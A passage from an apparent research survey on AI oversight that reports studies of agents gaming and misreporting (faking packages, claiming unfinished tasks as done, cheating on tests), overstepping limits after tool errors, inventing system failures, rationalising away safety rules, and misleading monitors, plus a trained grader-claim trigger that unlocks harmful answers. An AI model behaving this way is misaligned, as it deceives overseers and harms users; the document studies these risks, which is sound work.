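*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking the operator. In its warehouse example, a mobile robot arm proposes a fast retrieval from a top shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket, so the stack will probably topple. The operator can't see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The retrieval is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking carries a penalty of 100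 and wouldn't change the operator's decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack falls.

If the operator took a question to mean that the robot had found a hazard, the operator would stop the retrieval. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 more on average than never asking, even if there is only a 50% chance that the operator has these preferences. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn what a question means by watching outcomes or by noticing when the robot asks, though Tong analyses this only in part.

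An exception that let the robot skip asking when the operator's answer was certain would apply here, and the robot would truthfully report that the exception's condition was met. But the answer was certain only because the operator didn't know about the bracket, and the robot should have told them about it.

### Reasons to interfere with what the overseer sees

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever obstruct what that person sees. They count an action as interference if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but give the person strictly more information. They find three incentives for such interference.

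**Passing on what only the assistant knows.** A user asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions won't work with the user's other software, but it can't tell the user and can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever the user picks will work.

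A user who knows the assistant's policy for removing entries from a list learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, and they prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids the second kind. The assistant has no reason to hide individual entries if it has no private information or can freely tell the user everything it knows. They don't expect the second condition to hold fully in practice, because messages take effort to read and people misunderstand them.

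**Finding out what the person wants.** A user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, both built for ordinary processors. The assistant will later choose machines for the user, so it needs to know whether the user prefers ones built for graphics chips. If it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals the preference. This interferes with the user's view under both definitions. The incentive goes away if the user and the assistant can talk to each other, or if the user plays optimally. But optimal play might mean picking the first machine as a code for "I prefer graphics chips", which few people would do.

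An assistant can sometimes do better by withholding information if that makes the user's decision easier. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal chances. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues model the user as making more mistakes when the options are close in value. With their error parameter set to 1, a user who sees the summary chooses between an expected value of 4 and 0, and gets about 3.93 on average. A user who sees the manual chooses between 1 and 0 or between 7 and 0, with equal chances, and gets about 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though neither side has any private information. If the user always chose the better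 option, the assistant would have no need to withhold anything.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a person picks one of five products. The person sees one attribute of each product, while the assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide products from the person. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide as many products as possible, which amounts to making the choice for them. When the assistant had no private information, every hidden product lowered the payoff, and hiding became more beneficial as the assistant's private information increased. The simulations use a simple model of human error, so they don't show how often an assistant working with real people would have reason to hide options from them.

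An assistant sometimes does better by revealing information than by hiding it. In another of their examples, the assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation fails half the time. The user wants to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user should not run the experiment. The assistant therefore turns logging back on, errors included, so the user can tell whether the installation worked.

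These results make an exception such as "proceed if the overseer lacks the information to decide" harder to enforce. An assistant could remove information for the user's benefit and trigger the exception as a side effect. An auditor who found entries missing from a list would have to know the assistant's whole policy to tell filtering from tampering. If the assistant can message the user, a reasonable rule is that it must show the full list with a recommendation, because it then has much less justification for hiding anything.

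### Learning a goal by asking

In the off-switch game, the person's answer reveals a value of U that was already fixed. In other designs, the answer determines the system's goal, and the system can influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent, whose answer is final. The child can score 10 if the goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine, because banking is the easier goal.

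A learning process is uninfluenceable if the world fixes the goal, and the system's experience is only evidence about which world it is in. For a goal g, a possible world w and a history h of actions and observations, this means that

P(g | h) = Σ_w P(g | w) P(w | h)

where P(g | w) doesn't depend on anything the system does. A process is unriggable if the average goal that the system expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. In the example, everything depends on what the parents would say:

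| What the parents would say | Kind of process | What the choice of parent changes |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even odds of "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | Nothing |
| Each answers independently, with even odds | Unriggable but influenceable | The goal, whenever they disagree, though the odds stay even |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the goal |

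In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. Now suppose that asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have earned 10 instead of 9 when judged by the banking goal, and 1 instead of 0 when judged by the medical goal. The child has given up reward under both goals to steer the answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable process never does this, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the goals makes the best policy do it.

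An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is to win for that side. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that its goal becomes a win for its opponent. The two goals remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program still gains from the swap because losing is much easier than winning.

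Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid. An agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 reward for each step. The money gave a reward of 10 under the banking goal, and the stethoscope gave 1 under the medical goal. In one version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent learned to walk to the mother, hear an answer it could already predict and walk back to the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.

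In another version, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent's goal was half banking and half medicine until it asked. It therefore learned not to ask and went straight for the money, which scored 4.9 under its mixed goal. Under the goal that either parent would have given it, this scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

This second agent closely resembles a party that leaves a trigger unrepaired. The rule "if the goal is unclear, aim for the average" is a reasonable exception, and the agent kept it in force by not asking a question whose answer was entirely predictable from its own model. It made no false report, and a log would show only that it never spoke to either parent.

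Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the causal diagrams from the previous section to describe when a system has no such reason. If feedback affects the payoff only through the system's own later actions, the system's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This rules out avoiding a question to keep a convenient goal, but not everything an overseer might object to. The assistant that disguised a machine on the cluster was also making the user's choice more informative, by showing the user something false.

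Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to the answer a parent would have given if the system had followed some fixed default course. The system's real actions can't change that answer. They warn that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so avoiding the problem means deciding a great deal in advance. An overseer who wants to change the robot's instructions during a shift will therefore probably have to accept some risk that the robot influences which instructions it gets.

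## How training can teach a model that a rule does not apply

The grid agent kept a convenient goal by never asking its parents. A language model can avoid a rule even more easily, by concluding that the rule doesn't cover the case. It changes nothing in its environment and may report every fact correctly. The exception exists only in a sentence or two of its reasoning, and an overseer can catch it only by reading that reasoning.

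Many current models write such sentences before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and they call models trained to produce it reasoning models. Saying that a model "argues" something means only that this text contains the argument.

### Why an excuse is easier to learn than defiance

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Suppose training rewards answers that the model's rules forbid. A well-behaved model might write "this is against my rules and I'll do it anyway" once in a million attempts, and "this is minor, so the rule doesn't cover it" once in a hundred. With 256 attempts per training step, the excuse appears two or three times in the first step. The open defiance probably won't appear even in 60 steps, or about 15,000 attempts. Both would earn the same score, but only the excuse appears often enough for training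 to reinforce it.

The forum post *RL creates split personas* makes this argument without the numbers. It adds that rewarding a model for breaking a rule teaches it both that breaking rules is fine in general and that it is fine in situations like that one. The rest of the training cancels most of the general lesson but leaves part of the narrower one, so a model could behave well almost everywhere and still break its rules in one setting. The post also predicts that more training in good character will produce more excuses, because a stronger character is harder to reconcile with the rewarded act. It presents no new experiments and describes its account as far from proven.

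### Training that rewarded a forbidden answer

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran an experiment that bears on the prediction. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, and wrote three constitutions for it, which are documents that set out how a model should behave. All three contain the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses to six others. The original model lacks the last two preferences, so those rules make it easy to see whether a model has learned its constitution.

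One constitution gives no reason for the rules, and another says they bind the model because the constitution assigns them. The last derives the other four rules from loyalty to America, so the model should refuse to help with harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

Khursheed and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each constitution. They first used invented documents describing the rules, then sample answers that followed them, and then reinforcement learning in which another AI model judged whether each answer followed the constitution. After this training, the copies almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

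The next stage of training rewarded the models for breaking the harm rule. Each step included 16 harmful requests in two forms, one plain and one rewritten as a mathematics problem with variables, an objective and constraints. A judge rewarded full answers to the mathematical version and penalised full answers to the plain one. In effect, the training made an exception for mathematical wording, although none of the constitutions contained one.

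The researchers then tested the models on 313 other harmful requests, also recast as mathematics. This is the share that drew a seriously harmful answer:

| Model and training | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Models with a constitution | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Models with a constitution, which the judge also enforced on the other requests | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |
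| Model with a constitution that lacked the harm rule | under 1% | 59% | not reported |

Training on a constitution slowed the change but made little difference after 120 steps. Enforcing the constitution on the other requests slowed it more, though the rate of harmful answers was still climbing when the experiment ended. The harm rule doesn't seem to be the cause of the slowdown, because the model without that rule changed just as slowly. All the models with a constitution started from a very low rate, so the slowdown is more likely because early training had few harmful answers to reinforce.

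The models' reasoning differed much more than their answers. Khursheed and colleagues had another AI model label the text before each harmful answer. By the end, 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution came after an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% of those from the original model. The original often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem and gave no justification. The paper's title comes from reasoning that described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". Given a request about buying things with stolen card details, one model called it a "non-lethal crime" and another reasoned that it involved crime "but not violence".

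Part of this gap could come from a habit of checking. The sample answers in the constitution training included reasoning about the rules, so these models would mention rules more often whatever they went on to do. Their reasoning called the request harmful, or asked whether to answer it, before about 86% of their harmful answers, compared with 24% for the original model. The constitution had taught them to make this check, but it rarely stopped them from answering. Even among harmful answers that followed such a check, the models with a constitution narrowed the rule about 72% of the time, compared with 25% for the original.

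### Wording and reminders

The harm rule was already tightly worded, which left little room to follow Achmiz's advice to tighten rules that turn out to have exceptions. It states that "a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased or presented", which covers mathematical wording, and it names crimes that injure others. The constitution that assigns the rules also describes arguments for an exception as "addressed to the wrong party", because only OpenAI can amend it. The model trained on that constitution still argued its way out of the rule about as often as the other two models. No rule can define every word it uses, and the models' arguments focused on the meaning of "serious harm".

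When Khursheed and colleagues put the constitution back into the prompt, the rate of harmful answers fell in all 12 of the trained models they tried, but most of the effect of the training remained. They also started the model's reasoning for it with a sentence about checking the request against the constitution. Compared with a neutral opening sentence, this turned a harmful answer into a refusal in 524 of 3,458 cases and a refusal into a harmful answer in 153, a net gain of about 11 refusals per hundred cases.

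The trigger can be arbitrary. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues took the original model, without any constitution training, and rewarded it for answering harmful requests only when they followed a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders and to dislike cautious answers. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. After 150 steps, it answered 96% of the requests harmfully with the paragraph and fewer than 1% without it. The grader's wishes appeared as a reason to answer in the reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers. A similar paragraph without the trigger words also had some effect. Any user can easily fake this trigger, because the model can't check the claim.

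The same thing happened to a lesser degree with a different rule. Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested them on tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. The models were instructed to stop and flag the faulty test. On one of the two benchmarks, cheating by the original model rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, although one of their five rules forbids it. Some of the character training survived, as the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on text tasks unlike the ones that had rewarded cheating.

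These results come from one small model and deliberately artificial training, as Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge. The coding result is the more realistic of the two, because programming tasks that accidentally reward cheating are a more common problem, whereas no developer would knowingly reward harmful answers to mathematics problems. Even so, every task in the coding training was open to cheating.

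### When the rules are only in the prompt

In the constitution experiment, the models learned the rules before the forbidden behaviour. Howe and Carroll (2025) reversed the order in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, towards a certain behaviour, then put rules against that behaviour in its prompt.

The experiments covered five settings. In one, training rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the prompt later asked for harmlessness. In the other four, which have little to do with safety, training rewarded choosing the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff, and the prompt asked for the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the rules in the prompt less and less. A larger model scored their reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the scores rose in all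 five settings. One author independently rated 50 of the examples, and 46 of these ratings were within a point of the larger model's.

In one case, a model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to action against racism. The preference settings are more informative because the same scenarios produced excuses in both directions, and the reasoning followed the training more closely than the merits of the case. A model that had learned caution argued that its instructions to take risks really called for caution, and a model that had learned to take risks argued that its instructions to be cautious really called for risk.

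Howe and Carroll's main prompt asked the model what it believed the right answer was before it went through the rules, which might have encouraged it to justify that answer afterwards. When they instead told the model just to follow the rules, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. They also used small models and only about 60 test questions in each setting, so the direction of the effect is probably more informative than its size.

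This matters for rules that an operator adds after training. A company that buys a model and writes "never enter without clearance" into its prompt doesn't know which behaviour earlier training rewarded. If training rewarded completing deliveries, the model may interpret the rule the way the small model interpreted its instructions.

### Whether an overseer can catch the excuse

A model's written excuse for ignoring a rule should be easy to catch, since it names the rule and the reason. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's reasoning, could look for such excuses during training. If these became more common, it would be a sign that the model is learning to break its rules.

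Howe and Carroll found that the excuse can also mislead a monitor. They used the untrained version of the same small model as a monitor and showed it each answer twice, once alone and once with the reasoning. As training went on, the monitor more often flagged an answer correctly when it saw only the answer but approved it when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning misled a more capable monitor in at most 2 of 60 cases at every stage of training. But developers often use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive.

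This failure can happen without the model hiding anything, so an overseer who checks only for lies would miss it. Howe and Carroll point out that a chain of thought can accurately record the model's reasoning and still mislead, if that reasoning was working towards a fixed conclusion.

Sometimes a model cheats without giving any excuse in its reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues summarise a related experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026), *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*, which gave models a character that favoured cheating, opposed it or was neutral, and then rewarded cheating. The models with an anti-cheating character that still learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning, and more cheating that their reasoning never mentioned. In their own programming tests, Khursheed and colleagues found a similar pattern on one benchmark, where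 three different monitors all caught a smaller share of the cheating by constitution-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the constitution-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. On the other benchmark, the monitors caught most of the cheating by both kinds of model.

Good character training often prevents the behaviour, but when it fails to, it can lower d, the chance of detection in the payoff condition. An operator who sees fewer open violations after such training therefore can't tell from that number alone how many violations remain.

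### Whether it helps to explain the rules

A model may be less likely to bend a rule if it knows what the rule is for. As Khursheed and colleagues describe it, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of bare rules with the same rules plus an explanation of the values behind them. The explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their own rules to justify breaking them.

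Khursheed and colleagues found almost no such benefit. After training that rewarded harmful answers, their three models gave such answers at similar rates, and argued around the harm rule about equally often and in much the same way, whether their constitution gave a value as the reason for the rule, cited only its own authority or gave no reason.

The results most plausibly differ because Li and colleagues tested finished models on fixed questions, where nothing rewarded breaking the rule. In an unclear case with no reward either way, an explanation can settle how the model interprets the rule. But when every training step rewards the forbidden answer, an interpretation that leads to refusal earns less reward, however well the constitution supports it. The explanation does not change E − R. If this is the reason, both results can be right, and explaining a rule can prevent careless misreading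 but not misreading that training keeps rewarding.

The kind of reason given for refusing could also matter. Loyalty to America is an indirect reason to refuse to help a thief. It explains why refusals matter to the country but gives little guidance on which requests are harmful, which is what the excuses were about. Explaining how people get hurt might leave less room to call fraud harmless, though nobody has tested that here.

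The experiment also cannot rule out modest differences, because Khursheed and colleagues ran the initial training only once for each constitution. In one variant, where the judge enforced the constitution only on requests in plain wording, the model with assigned rules gave harmful answers to 25–31% of the mathematical requests, against 53–65% for the model with the American value and 45–58% for the one with bare rules. This apparent advantage for "because the constitution assigns it" did not recur in the other settings. The clearest test would be to take the models that Li and colleagues trained and reward them for breaking their rules.

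### "This is only a test"

The belief that a situation is simulated can serve as an excuse for breaking nearly every rule about consequences, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation, whereas most excuses apply to only one rule at a time. Rules seldom contain an exception for tests, so a model that relies on one has added it itself, and its own judgment is the only evidence that the situation is a test.

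*RL creates split personas* suggests how training could teach a model to believe that its situation is simulated and its limits don't apply. Suppose every training task is a simulation, and the model gets a reward of 1 for breaking into a system it shouldn't touch and 0.2 for staying within its limits. A model that always concludes the task is simulated, and so breaks in, gets 1, while a model that sometimes concludes the task is real and holds back gets less on average. Training therefore favours concluding that the task is simulated, regardless of the evidence.

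Now suppose a fraction r of the tasks involve real systems, with a penalty F for breaking into one. A model that always assumes it is in a simulation scores 1 − rF on average. A model that can tell the difference and holds back when the system is real scores 1 − 0.8r. The second model scores higher only if F is above 0.8, and then by r(F − 0.8). With one real task in a thousand and a penalty of 10, that is less than 0.01 per task, which noise in the score could easily hide. According to the post, developers are unlikely to have any such tasks, since they would have to let a model attack real systems in order to punish it, so r is probably zero.

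Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of its Claude models had argued that real targets were simulated, in reasoning that would have persuaded some of its own monitors. The company looked for the origin of this kind of reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause. The reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of the post's account. Anthropic does suspect that tasks that reward cheating are the main reason some of its models push past boundaries more than others. It also found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

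Anthropic then ran its models through simulated tasks that they could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning had treated the situation as fake in some way. The model that misbehaved most usually decided that the whole environment was a simulation. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. The models seem to have applied an exception for fake situations, with more than one way of deciding that a situation was fake. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the environments really were simulations, so the tests can't show how the models would act if they wrongly believed a real situation was fake.

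A model can also find an exception by reading an instruction too broadly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, an OpenAI agent read an instruction not to send messages about its task as covering safety notifications, and OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation". The cause could have been motivated reasoning or an ordinary misunderstanding, since either can lead an agent to write the same sentence. Telling them apart would require varying what the agent stood to gain and checking whether its reading of the instruction changed.

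## What AI agents do when tools and information fail

A model can argue its way around a safety rule while all its equipment works, but most exceptions to such rules concern equipment or information that has failed. During 2026, several research groups deliberately broke agents' tools or took information away from them, and recorded what the agents did. Most of this work shows agents exceeding their limits after a fault, and a smaller part shows them inventing faults or hiding real ones. A brief search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no experiment testing whether agents cause faults.

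The agents in these experiments generally had no written exception to use. They were given a task, and sometimes a limit, before a tool or source of information failed. The results therefore show how agents behave in the conditions that exceptions cover, but not how much an exception would change that behaviour.

### Going too far after an ordinary error

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday jobs such as summarising a local file, running a script or fetching a web page. The agents worked in an isolated software environment that could fake errors, such as a missing file, a refused permission or a web page that no longer existed. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything harmful.

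In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with such an error (65%), the agent took at least one action rated medium or high in severity, and those runs averaged two such actions. Agents searched far beyond the task, contacted people who had nothing to do with it, weakened security settings and opened material they had no permission to see. In one early trial, an agent looking for a missing text file read every text file it could find in a researcher's public code. One contained questions from a well-known AI safety test, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

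The researchers applied the same classification to 406 runs without an error in which the agent had completed its task. They found one act of medium severity and none of high severity. The rate of harmful steps was 0.41 per 1,000 in these runs and 66.8 per 1,000 in runs with an error. Errors also made runs two to three times longer, but a longer run can't explain a higher rate per step. The more likely explanation is that an agent has little reason to look around once it has read the file.

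A language model did most of the classifying, following criteria the researchers had written. Experts who checked 260 behaviours agreed with it on 96.5% of the categories and 89.2% of the severity ratings, and a second model agreed 82% of the time on whether a run contained a violation. The 65% figure is therefore approximate, and some users might have allowed some of these acts. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap between the runs with and without errors.

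The agents mentioned only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviour in their final messages. Some of what they left out was a plan or a failed attempt, but they also left out 41% of the acts that succeeded. The share they reported varied greatly with the software around the model. Agents running GPT-5 reported 86% in OpenAI's Codex and 54% in Magentic-One, an open-source system.

More capable models didn't do better. Five of the 13 types of behaviour became more common with each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and letting the models think longer didn't reduce the violations. Jha and colleagues had too few runs per model to call this a firm trend.

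A rule that tells an agent to stop and report does little good if another setting restarts it. In a small pilot, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't retrieve a file, so it stopped and wrote down what it had found. But the researchers had switched on a setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, so it resumed and got around a network restriction to look for a file that had never existed. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not that it had saved the method in a memory that later agents would read.

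Similar things happen in normal use outside the laboratory. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues incidents that users of coding assistants reported. One user had asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent could have asked for a test credential, but it searched the user's computer for real ones. These reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

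### When the rule drops out of the summary

Agents also exceed their limits when those limits are no longer in the model's input. On a long task, the text an agent has produced and received eventually becomes too long for the model to take in at once. The surrounding software then replaces the older text with a summary, which can leave out the limits while keeping the goal.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary* with five models and 16 kinds of simulated work, including email, cloud services, refunds and purchasing. They varied whether the agent could still see the rule and whether a forbidden action was available. The agent could always finish the task by permitted means. Each cell of the table gives the share of 300 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

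| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in view | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rule missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

In another 250 runs on ten new kinds of task, with the rule missing and a forbidden action available, the agents broke the rule 62% of the time. The researchers then repeated those runs with the rule back in view and everything else unchanged, and no agent broke it. In a comparison on four of the tasks, agents never broke a rule when their summaries kept the rules, but did so in 87% of runs when the summaries left them out.

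One task was to prepare to roll back a faulty software release. The summary included the goal and the version to restore, but not the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. All five models went ahead without approval in every run.

These violations came from forgetting the rule, not from an incentive to break it. The agent stood to gain the same from the forbidden action whether or not it could see the rule, so if the gain had driven the violations, some should have continued once the rule was back. The agents didn't cause the loss either, because the researchers had set up the summaries to leave the rule out. The experiment also varied the urgency of the task, which is the closest it came to testing a larger E − R. With the rule missing and a forbidden action available, urgency raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, although one of the five models broke the rule slightly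 less often under pressure.

A summary could damage an exception in the same way. If the warehouse robot's summary kept "may enter if the signal is lost" but dropped "slowly", the robot would enter at full speed without having disputed any rule.

Forgetting can't explain the 9.3%, which is 28 runs in which the agent broke a rule it could see. The published counts show that all 28 came from one task, recovering a stored file for a research system. That task produced 78 violations in 200 runs. Agents broke rules only when a forbidden action was available, and only 50 of the 200 runs combined an available action with a missing rule. So at least 28 of the 78 violations happened with the rule in view, and the whole experiment contained only 28 of those. The same arithmetic for each model gives 10 violations in 10 runs with the rule in view for two models, 8 in 10 for a third and none for the other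 two.

Ying and colleagues call the behaviour in this task "path exhaustion", which suggests that the agent runs out of ordinary routes and then reaches outside the permitted system, although they say that a permitted course stayed open throughout. This task most resembles a tool failure, and three of the five models broke a rule that they could read. Keeping rules in the summary would have prevented most of the violations in this experiment, but not these.

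### Inventing a failure

An agent can also avoid a request by claiming that something is broken. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) begins with an incident in a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. The user threatened that the connection would die unless the agent handed over some information. The agent answered with what looked like a technical error message, although no error had occurred, and did so twice more as the user kept asking. When the user offered to go through the normal identity check, the agent carried on as usual.

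The researchers then tried to produce the behaviour under controlled conditions. GPT-4o played a bank employee who had to help a customer but could not do the one thing the customer wanted, and a second model played the increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers raised the pressure in levels, the first four of which added only threats and hints. Later levels removed the customer's data from the agent's view, flagged any step out of its role, stopped it from blaming bank policy and finally forbade it to retract any claim.

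In 360 turns at the first four levels, the agent never invented a failure. Instead, it sometimes broke its rules, leaking data from its instructions 62 times and stepping out of its role 26 times. It did invent failures in six of eight longer sessions, which had 60 turns each and were run at two of the harder levels. For example, it described a slow hand-off between two banking systems that its instructions never mentioned. Those six sessions had between 1 and 30 turns with an invented failure, and only four had more than five.

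These results have several limits. The experiment tested only GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then, and eight sessions are very few. More seriously, the instructions encouraged the behaviour. One early level allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations, another hinted at inventing failures, and each later level added to the instructions before it. The hardest level in the long sessions also showed the agent examples and fragments of error codes, and the agent completed the fragments. By then, the researchers had deliberately made it impossible to answer honestly and satisfy every rule.

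The hints alone weren't enough to make the agent invent a failure, because the 360 turns without an invented failure include the levels that contained hints. The design can't show whether the agent would still have invented failures with the honest exits closed and the hints removed. The faked crash that started the project never recurred in the controlled tests, perhaps because none of them repeated the user's threat.

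Two smaller findings bear on how to prevent this. Rodríguez and colleagues tried the agent in five departments of the bank, and at the first of the harder levels it invented failures in four of them. It didn't do so as a compliance officer, who can normally say "I am not authorised to comment". This suggests an agent is less likely to invent a failure if it has an honest refusal that fits its role. The researchers also tried giving the agent the correct billing data partway through. It used the data if they arrived before it had invented anything, and ignored them in all four trials in which it had already made up at least two answers. The researchers point out that each of these conditions had a single trial, so the pattern could be due to chance.

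### Hiding a failure

An agent may also have reason to conceal a fault. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a supervised project report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) studied agents that set up a computer to run someone else's software. Matter wrote small programs that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for instance because it was on a company's private server. Each program's tests could pass only if the agent made a fake package or changed the tests, so a pass proved fabrication.

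Two existing agent systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, faked the package in almost every early run, and both mostly recorded the result as a success, so the operator would have seen a working setup. Matter then added a rule to SetupX's prompt telling it not to build replacements and to report that the setup was impossible. SetupX still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one of those 15 runs, it repeated the rule and then called the fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Training can teach a model to use this kind of argument.

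Matter built a simpler agent to test which combinations of rules and ways to stop would help. The table shows how many of 16 runs contained a faked package.

| What the agent had | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule against fakes | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a line that forbids replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
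| A direct rule in the prompt, without the tool | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule and the tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool alone had no effect because neither model used it. The general policy helped only one model, probably because it covered "mock or fake data" but not packages. A direct rule worked much better, but in the 13 runs in which Qwen obeyed it, Qwen kept trying until it reached the 60-step limit. When filing a report ended the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 of 16 runs and reached the limit in the other.

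The same combination worked in the two existing systems only after changes. In SetupX, fakes fell from 15 of 16 runs to none once the agent could file its report through a tool instead of a line of text. In Repo2Run, fakes stayed at 13 of 16 runs after that change and fell to none only when Matter replaced the prompt with one that put less weight on passing the tests.

A result of 0 in 16 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. At this stage the project covered only two models and two impossible programs, and Matter judged the outcome from the tests without reading every log. However, larger experiments have found similar effects. According to the report, a study by Gomez across eight models found that a policy combined with a reporting channel cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3%.

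The agent in the bank invented a system failure that would have excused it, while the agent in the software task hid a missing package that should have ended the job. The sign of E − R predicts both results, but neither experiment varied what the agent stood to gain, so the match could have other causes. For example, both agents had training that favours helpful-looking answers, which could produce either kind of false report.

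In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested agents in simulated apps where an action such as a payment sometimes returned an error that didn't say whether it had gone through. The agent should check the outcome before trying again, because a repeated payment could charge the user twice and an abandoned one might never arrive. This fault alone made the weaker of the 16 models fail 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed.

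The same work also counted how often agents claimed success on unfinished tasks or reported actions they hadn't taken. This happened in 27.4% of runs in the normal version of the tasks and 61.4% in a version with four hazards at once. The hazards were a failed action, planted instructions, a contact who asked for changes and an app the agent wasn't supposed to alter, so the increase can't be attributed to the failed action alone. The 27.4% rate may matter more for exceptions, because it shows that agents make false claims even when nothing has gone wrong. An operator who relies on the agent's own account of whether an exception has been triggered is therefore using an unreliable source.

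### Noticing that something has failed

An agent can apply an exception honestly only if it recognises the trigger. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted a single fault into multi-step tasks and checked whether the agent treated the result as a problem, using six models and 1,920 trials. Some faults, such as a timeout or a missing tool, came with an explicit message. In others, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%.

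Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. Reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but were no more likely to reach the right end state.

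Suppose the warehouse robot is allowed to use its own judgment whenever its data look wrong, and 20 of every 1,000 readings are wrong but produce no error message. At these rates, the robot would spot about 12 of the 20 wrong readings and also suspect about 263 of the 980 correct ones. It would invoke the exception about 275 times, and only about 4% of those uses would be justified, even if the robot had no motive to avoid the rule. The calculation is rough, because the rates come from a different setting. A language model judged from each agent's text whether the agent had noticed a problem, and its agreement with a human coder was good but not perfect. The agents' instructions also told them to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have discouraged some from remarking on a strange value.

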